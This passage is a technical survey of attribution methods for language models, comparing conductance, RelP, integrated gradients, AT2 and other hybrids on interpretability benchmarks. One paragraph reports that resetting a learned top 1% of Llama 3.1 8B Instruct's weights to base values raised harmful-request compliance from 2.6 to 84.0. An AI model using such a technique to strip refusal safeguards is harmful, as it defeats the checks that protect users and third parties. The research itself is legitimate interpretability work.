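Conductance can also give a nonzero score to a unit whose activation is the same at the baseline and the input. The uniqueness results of Lundstrom and colleagues cover paths that never turn back, but an activation can rise and then fall as the input changes. Suppose F = a · b, where a = x and b rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then returns linearly to 0 at x = 2. The conductance of b is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, even though replacing its final value with its starting value would change nothing.

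Early tests on image classifiers did not clearly favour conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between conductance and the effect of removing single filters (groups of neurons), but 0.92 for gradient × activation. They point out that removing filters one at a time favours a method based on a single gradient. More encouragingly, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change a prediction. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje replaced 10% of a layer's neurons at once in a network that recognises digits. For the second layer, the average error in predicting the effect was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient times the activation difference.

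However, estimates based on a single gradient can be badly wrong in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored edges, the connections between units, and found that attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation (R²) in the true patching effects. It also overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. In the outlier that the paper examined, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly as the activation moved towards its reference value, so extrapolating from the initial gradient overestimated the total change.

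The small network above shows the opposite error, a score near zero for a unit that matters. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) mention such false negatives as a weakness of attribution patching. They used conductance to study three search-ranking models on many datasets because patching every component would have taken too much computation.

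### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (2025), short for relevance patching, keeps the single backward pass but, like GIM, changes its rules. These are the rules that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply to Llama:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its size | Treat the size as a constant |
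| SiLU, x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ | Treat the weights αⱼ as constants |
| Product of two computed quantities | Halve the gradient |

GIM also uses the rules for normalisation and products. The SiLU rule holds σ(x) fixed, which matters where SiLU is flat. At x = −1.28, SiLU has a value of about −0.28 but a slope of almost zero, so gradient × input gives a score of about 0. With σ(x) fixed at 0.22, the slope is 0.22 and the score is −0.28, which equals the whole output.

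Arora, Wu and colleagues prove that these rules preserve the total score from layer to layer. One backward pass therefore gives scores that add up to the total, while IG needs many passes to approximate an integral. The total is the output itself, measured from zero activations, rather than the difference in output between two prompts. If the layers had bias terms, which Llama's do not, part of the total would also have to be assigned to those terms.

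The rules give up implementation invariance, so two networks that produce the same output for every input can get different attributions. Suppose a network computes xyz. If it multiplies x and y first, halving the gradient at each multiplication gives z half of the credit and x and y a quarter each. If it multiplies y and z first, x gets half, and y and z get a quarter each.

As in Huang and Hahn's use of IG, fixing the attention weights also means that a neuron gets no credit for making a later head attend to the right word.

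The approximation seems good in practice. *RelP* compared RelP and attribution patching scores with activation patching results on 100 prompts for eight models, from Pythia 70M to Qwen2 7B. The RelP scores were closer to the activation patching results, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Arora, Wu and colleagues then compared RelP with activation-path IG on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", kept the top k neurons, and replaced all others with their average activations. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb on new inputs. IG needed more neurons and used ten backward passes, while RelP used one.

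### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether an attribution method can find a circuit, a small part of a model that carries out a task. The method ranks the model's units or the connections between them. MIB keeps the top-ranked ones, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a counterfactual prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

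Arora, Wu and colleagues report the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. The scores below are for connections between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. The tasks are arithmetic, a simple multiple-choice task (MCQA), easy and hard science questions (ARC), and indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to work out which of two people received something.

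| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Activation-path IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP ties with plain attribution patching in this benchmark's table, although Arora, Wu and colleagues call it the best method. They report only the best of several RelP variants, which gives it a small advantage. On average, neither version of IG did better than a single gradient. Every method except random did almost perfectly on the two easiest tasks, so the comparison depends on the other three tasks and one model.

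Results depend more on the type of unit scored than on the method used. When the methods ranked whole heads and MLP blocks instead of connections, attribution patching averaged 0.45 and IG averaged 0.41.

### Learning the ranking

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by gradient descent. Every unit H starts with a score s(H) of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and gives each unit a mask value:

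α(H) = σ(s(H) + c), with c chosen so that the mask values add up to k

Each unit's activation is replaced with α times its normal value plus 1 − α times its value from the counterfactual prompt, where α is the unit's mask value. The method adjusts the units' scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, the mask values are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 for a budget of k = 1, and 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41 for k = 2. Every mask value grows with the budget, so units selected under a smaller budget are also selected under a larger one.

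Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are a form of IG. These scores equal the IG scores minus the average IG score, with extra weight on the middle of the path. Later steps move the scores away from IG because the mask already suppresses other units when each unit is measured.

The learned scores are neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them. For example, adding 10 to every score would change c but not the masks. The scores still need testing, because falling outside the theorem does not guarantee that they work.

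MIB covers 12 combinations of model and task. IOI runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the other tasks run on some of these models. The official leaderboard scores methods by their average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better. When the paper appeared, Matryoshka attribution led with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

That lead shows that the method is very good at finding units that support an answer, which is what its training rewards, but it doesn't show that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score about 1. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out units that oppose it. On the measure in the table above, that average implies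 a distance of at least 4.6, which is far worse than random.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise the problem and add compactness, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their standard method is better than IG for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others. They also find that conductance and IG-inputs agree closely on MIB, so the error in the simpler formula rarely matters there.

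The same procedure can score weights. Arora, Acharya and colleagues mixed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with those of the base model from which Meta trained it. Returning the top-scoring 1% of weights to their base values raised a measure of compliance with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. When a version of IG selected the 1% instead, compliance reached 59.5 and the model became much worse at following instructions (47.5 against 71.7). This is strong evidence for the selection because they changed the weights and measured the model's behavior.

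### Pruning neurons that score highly

A high score shows that a unit supports an output, whether or not that output is correct. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) suspected that some neurons produce confident answers through shortcuts, such as linking a keyword to an answer choice. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, they improved models by deleting high-scoring neurons.

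Their version of IG follows a path in the weights. If M is the model's highest logit and w the weight of a neuron, then

score = w × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂w at αw) dα

By the same theorem as before, the exact score is the drop in the highest logit when the weight is set to zero. The method averages this score over about ten examples. To choose what to delete, it prunes the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of each layer in turn, and keeps the combination of layer and percentage that gives the best accuracy.

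For Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It rose by 7.6 points on yes/no questions, 4.9 on sentiment, 3.6 on a test of cause and effect, and 0.7 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Random pruning generally did not help, so the gains seem to depend at least partly on the ranking.

The IG score cannot distinguish a harmful neuron from a useful one, since both raise the highest logit. The search over layers distinguishes them using the correct answers, although Ali and colleagues describe the method as working without labels. The search is also noisy. It compares 256 options (32 layers times eight pruning levels) by their accuracy on ten examples, which can take only 11 values, so many options must tie.

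### Finding a circuit for grammar

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, treat high scores as hypotheses. They used RelP to rank neurons in Pythia models by how much they help the model choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Then they intervened on the top k neurons in two ways:

necessity = the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when the neurons take their average values

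sufficiency = the share of the change from "is" to "are" that occurs when the neurons take their values from the other sentence

They looked for the smallest k at which both were at least 50%. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the circuit kept shrinking long afterward. In Pythia 1B, the circuit needed 42 neurons at the subject's position at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of them among the earlier 42. By the end of training, 18 neurons and a single attention head carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. The same circuit worked on other sentence types and on Wikipedia text.

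Yao and colleagues also used IG as a robustness check on RelP. The interventions are better evidence that the neurons matter, because two gradient methods can easily share an error.

Arora, Wu and colleagues also found that changing high-scoring neurons does not always change the model's top prediction. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they picked 23 high-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sorted them into six groups by the concepts they seemed to represent. Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the top prediction, usually in the expected way, but changing the group for "state" had no effect on it.

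### Features that predict strength but not direction

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

vector ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f equal to zero

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is its activation. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

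In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether scores for such features predict the effects of changing those features. They used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer, and sentences from film reviews. Their main test covered 116 features that were active often enough and had some weight in a sentiment classifier.

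Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attribution scores for features inside GPT-2 did not explain the model's output. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the features, using a linear model for one and a small neural network for the other. They then scored how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. To test each feature's causal effect on GPT-2, they increased its activation and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

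| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient × input (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | IG | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP and IG scores weakly predicted the size of the effect but did not predict its direction. The three attribution methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural probe, so their agreement was a poor guide to causal effects.

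This may not be a failure of IG alone, because a probe can use information that GPT-2 doesn't use when predicting the next word. Even a perfect explanation of such a probe would mispredict the effect of steering GPT-2.

Averaging the scores over many sentences can also make their signs unreliable. For a linear probe, the score of feature j in one sentence is wⱼ(fⱼ − f̄ⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight and f̄ⱼ its average activation in a reference sample. Averaged over thousands of similar sentences, fⱼ − f̄ⱼ is close to zero, and its sign is mostly due to chance. Steering increases fⱼ, so the sign of wⱼ is the natural prediction for the direction of its effect. This would explain why the plain weights predicted the direction when the attribution scores did not.

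Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features from individual sentences, these scores correlated weakly but positively with the direction of the effect (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one). The averaged scores correlated negatively with it (−0.31 and −0.44).

They also edited sentences so that the cause of a change in sentiment was known. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the methods ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. After they deleted the only sentiment word, the methods did so 52% of the time. The methods score the features present in the edited sentence, so there is little to score for a feature that disappeared with the deleted word.

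The causal measure is also noisy, because the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 77% of deletions and 70% of additions. Scoring the features for that difference directly, without a probe, would show how much of the mismatch comes from the attribution methods.

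## Combining gradient and attention scores

Attention weights take almost no extra computation but are the same for every target. Gradients depend on the target but can vanish when two tokens carry the same information. Researchers have therefore tried to combine the two. Some average the final scores from both methods, some multiply attention by gradients inside the model, and others use ablations to learn how much each attention head should count.

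Averaging the two sets of scores can easily produce a misleading ranking. Suppose three tokens have integrated gradients (IG) scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and attention scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45. The third token now ranks first, although its IG score is the lowest and it may only be an attention sink.

### Averaging finished scores

The top token in this example depends on IG's share of the average. The first token ranks highest if that share is above about 58%, and otherwise the third does. We can't determine the right share from the two sets of scores.

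*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) describes an older variant that divides each feature's average score by the standard deviation of its scores across methods. This penalizes features on which the methods disagree. In the example, the results are 1.4, 2.0 and 1.3, so the second token ranks first, although neither method ranked it first. Agreement between methods is a weak reason to call a token important, since both methods can also give a token similarly low scores.

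The scores also need a common scale before averaging. IG scores have the units of the target and can be negative, while attention weights lie between 0 and 1. Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, would turn IG scores of 2, 0 and −3 into 1, 0.6 and 0. A token with no effect then gets 0.6, and the token that lowered the target most gets 0, as if it were irrelevant. Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute values gives 0.4, 0 and −0.6, which preserves the signs and the zero.

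Even after scaling, attention weights can only add to the average because they are never negative. If the third token has a scaled IG score of −0.6 and an attention weight of 0.8, its average is 0.1, so a token that opposed the output seems to support it. Taking absolute values first would avoid this contradiction, but it would no longer show whether a token supported or opposed the output.

A weighted average keeps completeness only under certain conditions. If method m has weight wₘ and its scores add up to Tₘ, the combined scores add up to

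Σₘ wₘTₘ

When the combination weights sum to 1 and each method's scores add up to the same change in the target, the combined scores also add up to that change. Two IG maps with different baselines still combine meaningfully, because their combined scores add up to the output at the input minus the weighted average of the outputs at the baselines. Attention weights add up to 1 regardless of the target. Multiplying them by the change in the target would give the right total, but random scores that sum to 1 would also pass the completeness check if scaled this way.

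### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Multiplication inside the model uses more information than an average, because each attention weight has its own gradient. Eggen and colleagues justify the product with a first-order approximation. If g is the target as a function of one head's attention weights Aᵢⱼ, then

g(A) ≈ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ · ∂g/∂Aᵢⱼ

Multiplying attention weights by their gradients is gradient × input with the attention weights as the input and zero attention as the baseline. A softmax can never produce that baseline. The product still gives the sink in the example a score near zero, because its weight of 0.8 is multiplied by a gradient near zero.

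Grad-SAM, a method from 2021, sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies the gradients by the attention weights, and averages the products over heads and layers. This keeps only the contributions that raise the target, so a token that lowers the target overall can appear to raise it. Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 2, and another gives it a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2. The contributions are 0.8 and −1.0, which together slightly lower the target, but Grad-SAM keeps only the 0.8.

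Eggen and colleagues then use these products to compute Shapley values. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of their individual products. The tokens don't interact, so each token's Shapley value is its own product.

### Grad-ELLM

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* introduces a hybrid for models that generate text. Grad-ELLM uses gradients to weight the channels, which are the individual numbers in a vector, and attention to weight the tokens. For each layer it takes the output o of attention at the last position and computes

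w_c = ∂(logit of the next token)/∂o_c

scoreᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ · Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c)

Here vᵢ is the value vector of token i and λᵢ its token weight. Grad-ELLM adds the scores over a chosen number of layers and rescales them. This invented example has two channels, with w = (2, −1):

| Token | λ | Value vector | Σ_c w_c v_c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1.0 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The | 0 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0 |
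| not | 0.5 | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| dull | 0.8 | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.7 | 0 |

The start marker has the highest token weight but a low score, because its value vector is short. "The" scores zero because it has no token weight, while "dull" lowers the logit, so its score is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

With ordinary attention weights, the scores before the ReLU would add up to Σ_c w_c o_c. Grad-ELLM loses this property because it applies min-max scaling, instead of the softmax, to the query-key scores. For scores of 10, 5 and 2, the softmax gives weights of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003, while min-max scaling gives 1, 0.375 and 0. This is meant to reveal tokens that resemble the attended one and probably hold similar information. But the head took almost nothing from the second token, so its weight of 0.375 reflects information the model might have used more than information it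 used.

Like a plain attention map, Grad-ELLM also credits a position for information that it took in from other tokens in earlier layers.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification and two text-generation datasets, with the amount of retained text held equal. The figures are averages over the five datasets, and higher is better.

| Score | Comprehensiveness, first model | Comprehensiveness, second model | Sufficiency, first model | Sufficiency, second model |
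|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| IG | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |

Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness of the nine methods on both models, but its sufficiency is slightly below that of attention and IG. Its large lead on the first model again comes from BoolQ. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, against 0.57 for attention. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its comprehensiveness is 0.420 and attention's is 0.416.

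The min-max step seems to help mainly with tests that use the size of the scores. When the researchers removed the top-ranked tokens outright, the version with ordinary softmax weights did better on Llama (0.284 against 0.269, where higher is better). Grad-ELLM's speed is a clearer advantage. On film reviews, it took 0.32 seconds per text on Llama, about the same as reading off the attention weights, while IG with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds.

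### CA-LIG

Grad-ELLM adds up the layers without tracing how information moves between them. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, try to trace it with a method called CA-LIG (context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients). For each layer, it

1. moves the vectors entering the layer from a baseline to their actual values, computes IG, and sums over the dimensions to get one relevance score R per token;
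2. computes the gradient of the target with respect to every attention weight in the layer;
3. multiplies each gradient by the token's normalised relevance and averages over the heads;
4. adds the identity matrix, as attention rollout does, and rescales each row.

It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. A coefficient can also mix in the relevance scores as a separate term, but Mersha and Kalita set it so that this term is zero in all their experiments.

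Step 3 uses the gradients of the attention weights but not the weights themselves. An attention weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5 therefore counts as much as a weight of 0.9 with the same gradient. The signs are also hard to interpret, because a relevance of −0.5 and a gradient of −2 multiply to +1, which looks like support.

Each layer's IG scores satisfy completeness before step 3, but the normalisation and multiplication break it. Mersha and Kalita describe the total as approximately conserved. *LIG* (2026) preserves completeness by applying IG separately across each attention block and each MLP. Completeness then holds at every boundary, so credit can pass from one block to the next.

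Mersha and Kalita tested CA-LIG on BERT with film reviews and newsgroup posts, on two multilingual models with Amharic hate speech, and on an image classifier. Their main numerical test for text measured how well the top-scoring 5% to 50% of tokens matched the tokens people had marked in film reviews. CA-LIG matched them better than IG, attention rollout and the other baselines, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

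Only the image experiments measured the effect of removing the selected parts. Deleting the patches each method ranked as most important left an average confidence of 0.215 with CA-LIG and 0.346 with IG, where lower is better. An earlier method that also combines attention and gradients reached 0.237, so most of the gain over IG may be possible without CA-LIG's extra steps. Those steps take a lot of computation, about 600 forward and backward passes per text for a 12-layer BERT with 50 integration steps. Mersha and Kalita have not yet tried the method on models that generate text.

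### PR-XAI

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) treats the problem as ranking nodes in a network and uses PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders designed to rank web pages. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), an earlier method from two of the same researchers, computed the maximum flow through such a network.

Its best version, PR-AG, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads. Every token gets one node per layer plus one more, so the six tokens of "It is cute.", including the special tokens, have 42 nodes in a six-layer model. The averaged products become the weights of the edges between neighbouring layers. An imaginary walker follows an edge 85% of the time, choosing heavier edges more often, and jumps to a random node 15% of the time:

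x ← 0.85 · P x + 0.15 · v

P holds the probabilities of following each edge, v gives every node the same chance of being the destination of a jump, and x converges to the share of time the walker spends at each node. The error shrinks by at least 15% per step, so 50 steps reduce it to at most 0.03% of its starting size.

PageRank may add little to PR-XAI's scores beyond simple sums of attention × gradient products. The method links two nodes with edges in both directions and gives both edges the same weight before normalising. A random walker that never jumped would therefore visit each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges. The jumps change this, but the scores are probably still close to the simple sums. Comparing the two directly would show how much the walk contributes.

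The main tests used BERT classifiers on five datasets. Azarkhalili and colleagues replaced the top 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of tokens with mask tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted probability. A larger average fall is better.

| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| IG | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
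| Best of 13 existing methods | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |
| PageRank on attention | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| PageRank on gradients | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.406 | 0.413 | 0.372 |
| PageRank on the product (PR-AG) | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

The last three rows are the most direct evidence so far that attention and gradients complement each other. They share the same algorithm, models and test, and the product beats the better of its two factors by 0.019 to 0.040 on every dataset. PR-AG leads the best existing method by at most 0.009, and on Yelp it loses to PartialLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network. The table has no row for random scores, so it does not show how much of each fall comes from damaging the text.

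PR-AG took 4.9 seconds on the SST-2 test, compared with 4.5 for IG and 0.9 for raw attention. The method does not yet apply to models that generate text. Attention in those models runs in only one direction, and Azarkhalili and colleagues expect this to concentrate importance on the later tokens.

### Learning how much each head counts

All of these hybrids fix the formula in advance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead fits a formula to the effects of ablations. Its method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), is based on the observation that some heads copy information from the context while others attend to places that seem unrelated to the answer.

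AT2 scores sources, which can be tokens, sentences or passages. For each head h in layer ℓ, it adds up the attention weights on the tokens of a source s and averages the result over the tokens of the answer. This gives one number per head, a_ℓh(s). The source's score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

τ(s) = Σ_ℓh θ_ℓh · a_ℓh(s)

Each head has one coefficient θ_ℓh, which is the same for every text. This invented example has two heads, with coefficients of 2 and 0.1:

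| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean attention | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 1.205 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.280 |

Mean attention selects sentence C because head 2 concentrates on it. AT2 selects A because head 1 better predicts the effects of ablation. AT2's coefficients can be negative, so a source can get a negative score even though attention weights are never negative.

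To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's answers. For each answer, they ran 32 ablations in which every source had a 50% chance of removal. They removed a source by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads. For each ablation, they recorded the answer's probability p as log(p/(1 − p)). AT2's prediction for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the remaining sources. The fitting procedure starts with equal coefficients and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the recorded values.

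Because each source is missing about half the time, AT2 can also give some credit to both copies of a repeated fact, which removing one source at a time may miss. But multiplying all the scores by ten does not change a correlation, so AT2 scores have no natural unit and do not satisfy completeness.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also used it to find which of a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts influenced its final response. They measured accuracy with the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat mean attention and the length of the gradient, and performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each new text. Mean attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, which suggests that the attention weights contained useful information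 that was lost in the averaging.

AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from a general set of instructions as with coefficients learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. No simple rule seems able to replace learned coefficients, because the large ones were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly across layers in Llama.

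| Method | Cost of preparation | Cost per new explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | none | reading the attention weights |
| Gradient length | none | at least one backward pass |
| Separate model for each text | none | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| AT2 | about 64,000 forward passes | less than half a forward pass |

The half pass includes recomputing attention weights that fast implementations do not store. AT2's preparation starts to save compute overall after about 2,000 explanations if the alternative needs 32 ablations per explanation, and after about 250 if it needs 256. Direct ablation takes less compute to explain a handful of answers. The comparison did not include IG, so it does not show whether AT2 is more accurate than IG.

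### Choosing weights for a quality measure

Two years before the latest hybrids, Decker and colleagues had proposed a general way to choose the weights in an average of finished scores. The user first picks a quality measure, such as infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)² over random alterations of the input

The predicted change comes from the attribution scores of the altered features. An optimiser then finds the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise the measure for one prediction. This is a quadratic problem with a single best value, so standard software solves it quickly.

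Decker and colleagues prove that the squared error of a weighted average of methods' predictions equals the weighted average of their squared errors minus a term for their disagreement. If the actual change is 1.0 and two methods predict 0.6 and 1.2, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average prediction, 0.9, has a squared error of only 0.01. If the second method instead predicts exactly 1.0, the average prediction is 0.8, with a squared error of 0.04, which is worse than using the second method alone. Optimised weights avoid this, at least on the alterations used to fit them, because they can give one method all the weight.

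The experiments used image classifiers. For DeiT, a transformer, the best single method had an infidelity of 0.385. A plain average of seven methods was worse, at 0.449, but the optimised average reached 0.335. The best weights varied widely between images and have to be fitted again for every prediction, whereas AT2 reuses its coefficients on new text.

### When the test is also the training signal

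AT2 and Grad-ELLM were both tuned to roughly the same measures used to test them, so they should be expected to do well. AT2's fitting procedure maximises almost the same thing that the linear datamodeling score measures. Grad-ELLM's number of layers was chosen from 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for each model and dataset, using the same measures that later ranked the methods. If five settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would on average score about 1.2 standard deviations too high. That could account for Grad-ELLM's narrow lead over the runner-up on the second model, 0.520 against 0.517. Choosing the number of layers on half of the texts and reporting results on the other half would remove this bias.

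Testing on held-out data can rule out this kind of overfitting, and both fitted methods pass. AT2 works on texts from datasets it was not trained on. Decker and colleagues fitted their weights to 50 alterations and evaluated them on 200 others. The gains also held when the type of alteration changed from blurring pixels to replacing them with zeros or the image's average.

A held-out test cannot show whether the measure was worth optimising, because optimising for one measure can give worse results on another. When Decker and colleagues chose weights for low infidelity on the image model VGG16, the explanations were less stable under small changes to the image than those from a plain average (0.644 against 0.596; lower is better). When they chose weights for stability on DeiT, infidelity was 0.407, worse than the best single method's.

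Cohen-Wang and colleagues can reasonably answer this objection to AT2. They define influence as the effect of removing a source, so they need only predict that effect accurately and with little compute. The objection matters more to someone who reads the scores as an account of how the model used its context. For that reader, a useful test would replace sources with other text instead of blocking attention to them, since Basu and Chakraborty found that this change could reverse a conclusion about attention. Another would refit the same linear model with features from outside the network, such as a sentence's length and the number of words it shares with the answer. If those features predicted the ablation effects nearly as well, AT2 would still be a good predictor, but its success would be weak evidence about attention.

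## Selection policies with interchangeable scoring methods

AT2 predicts how removing part of a prompt would change a model's answer, which may be all that someone who wants a shorter prompt needs. The rule that turns such scores into a chosen set is a selection policy. It has five parts:

- a target, the output to explain;
- a scorer, the attribution method that supplies the numbers;
- a grouping, which says whether the policy chooses tokens, sentences or longer segments;
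- a budget, which limits how much it may choose;
- an action, such as keeping, deleting, steering or training.

When top-k selection reduced "The plot was not dull" to two words, the target was the logit of "positive", each word was its own group, the budget was two, and the action was to delete the rest. Any of the attribution methods could act as the scorer:

```
function apply_policy(model, text, target, scorer, groups, budget, action):
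    scores = scorer(model, text, target)      # one number per token
    for each group g in groups:
        total[g] = sum of the scores of the tokens in g
    chosen = the groups with the highest totals, up to the budget
    return action(model, text, chosen)
```

A program can run the same selection policy with gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG) or attention weights by passing a different scoring function. But the results may differ for reasons unrelated to how well each method finds influential tokens.

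### What a fair swap requires

The most obvious problem with swapping scoring methods is that attention weights, unlike IG scores, are never negative. A policy that deletes the tokens most opposed to the target can therefore use IG scores but not attention weights. Ranking IG scores by absolute value makes the two methods more comparable.

If the policy keeps a fixed number of tokens, multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the selection, because the ranking stays the same. A threshold on the total score also depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the policy keeps the smallest set of tokens that holds 70% of the total score. If one scorer gives four tokens scores of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the policy keeps one token. If another gives them 3, 3, 2 and 2, it keeps three. The second scorer might do better only because the policy keeps more text.

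Grouping tokens into passages can also favour one scorer. Summing attention weights gives a 200-token passage with weights of 0.001 each a score of 0.2, higher than the 0.1 for a 20-token passage with weights of 0.005 each. IG scores can be positive or negative and partly cancel within a passage, so length affects their sum differently.

To be interchangeable, the methods also need the same access to the model, but IG requires the weights, while ablation requires only the outputs. A comparison should report how many passes each scorer used.

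### Steering with a few tokens

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it writes. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use attribution to build that vector. Their method, GrAInS, starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and explains a contrastive target:

target = log p(preferred answer) − log p(other answer)

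It computes IG with five steps and sums over the embedding dimensions. It then selects the three tokens with the highest scores and the three with the most negative ones. Next it replaces each set in turn with baseline embeddings and records how the vector at the last position changes in every layer. From 50 examples it extracts the main direction of change for each set, v⁺ and v⁻, and the steering vector for the layer is v = v⁺ − v⁻. During generation, every activation h becomes

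(h + λv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

so the direction changes but the length does not. The constant λ sets the strength.

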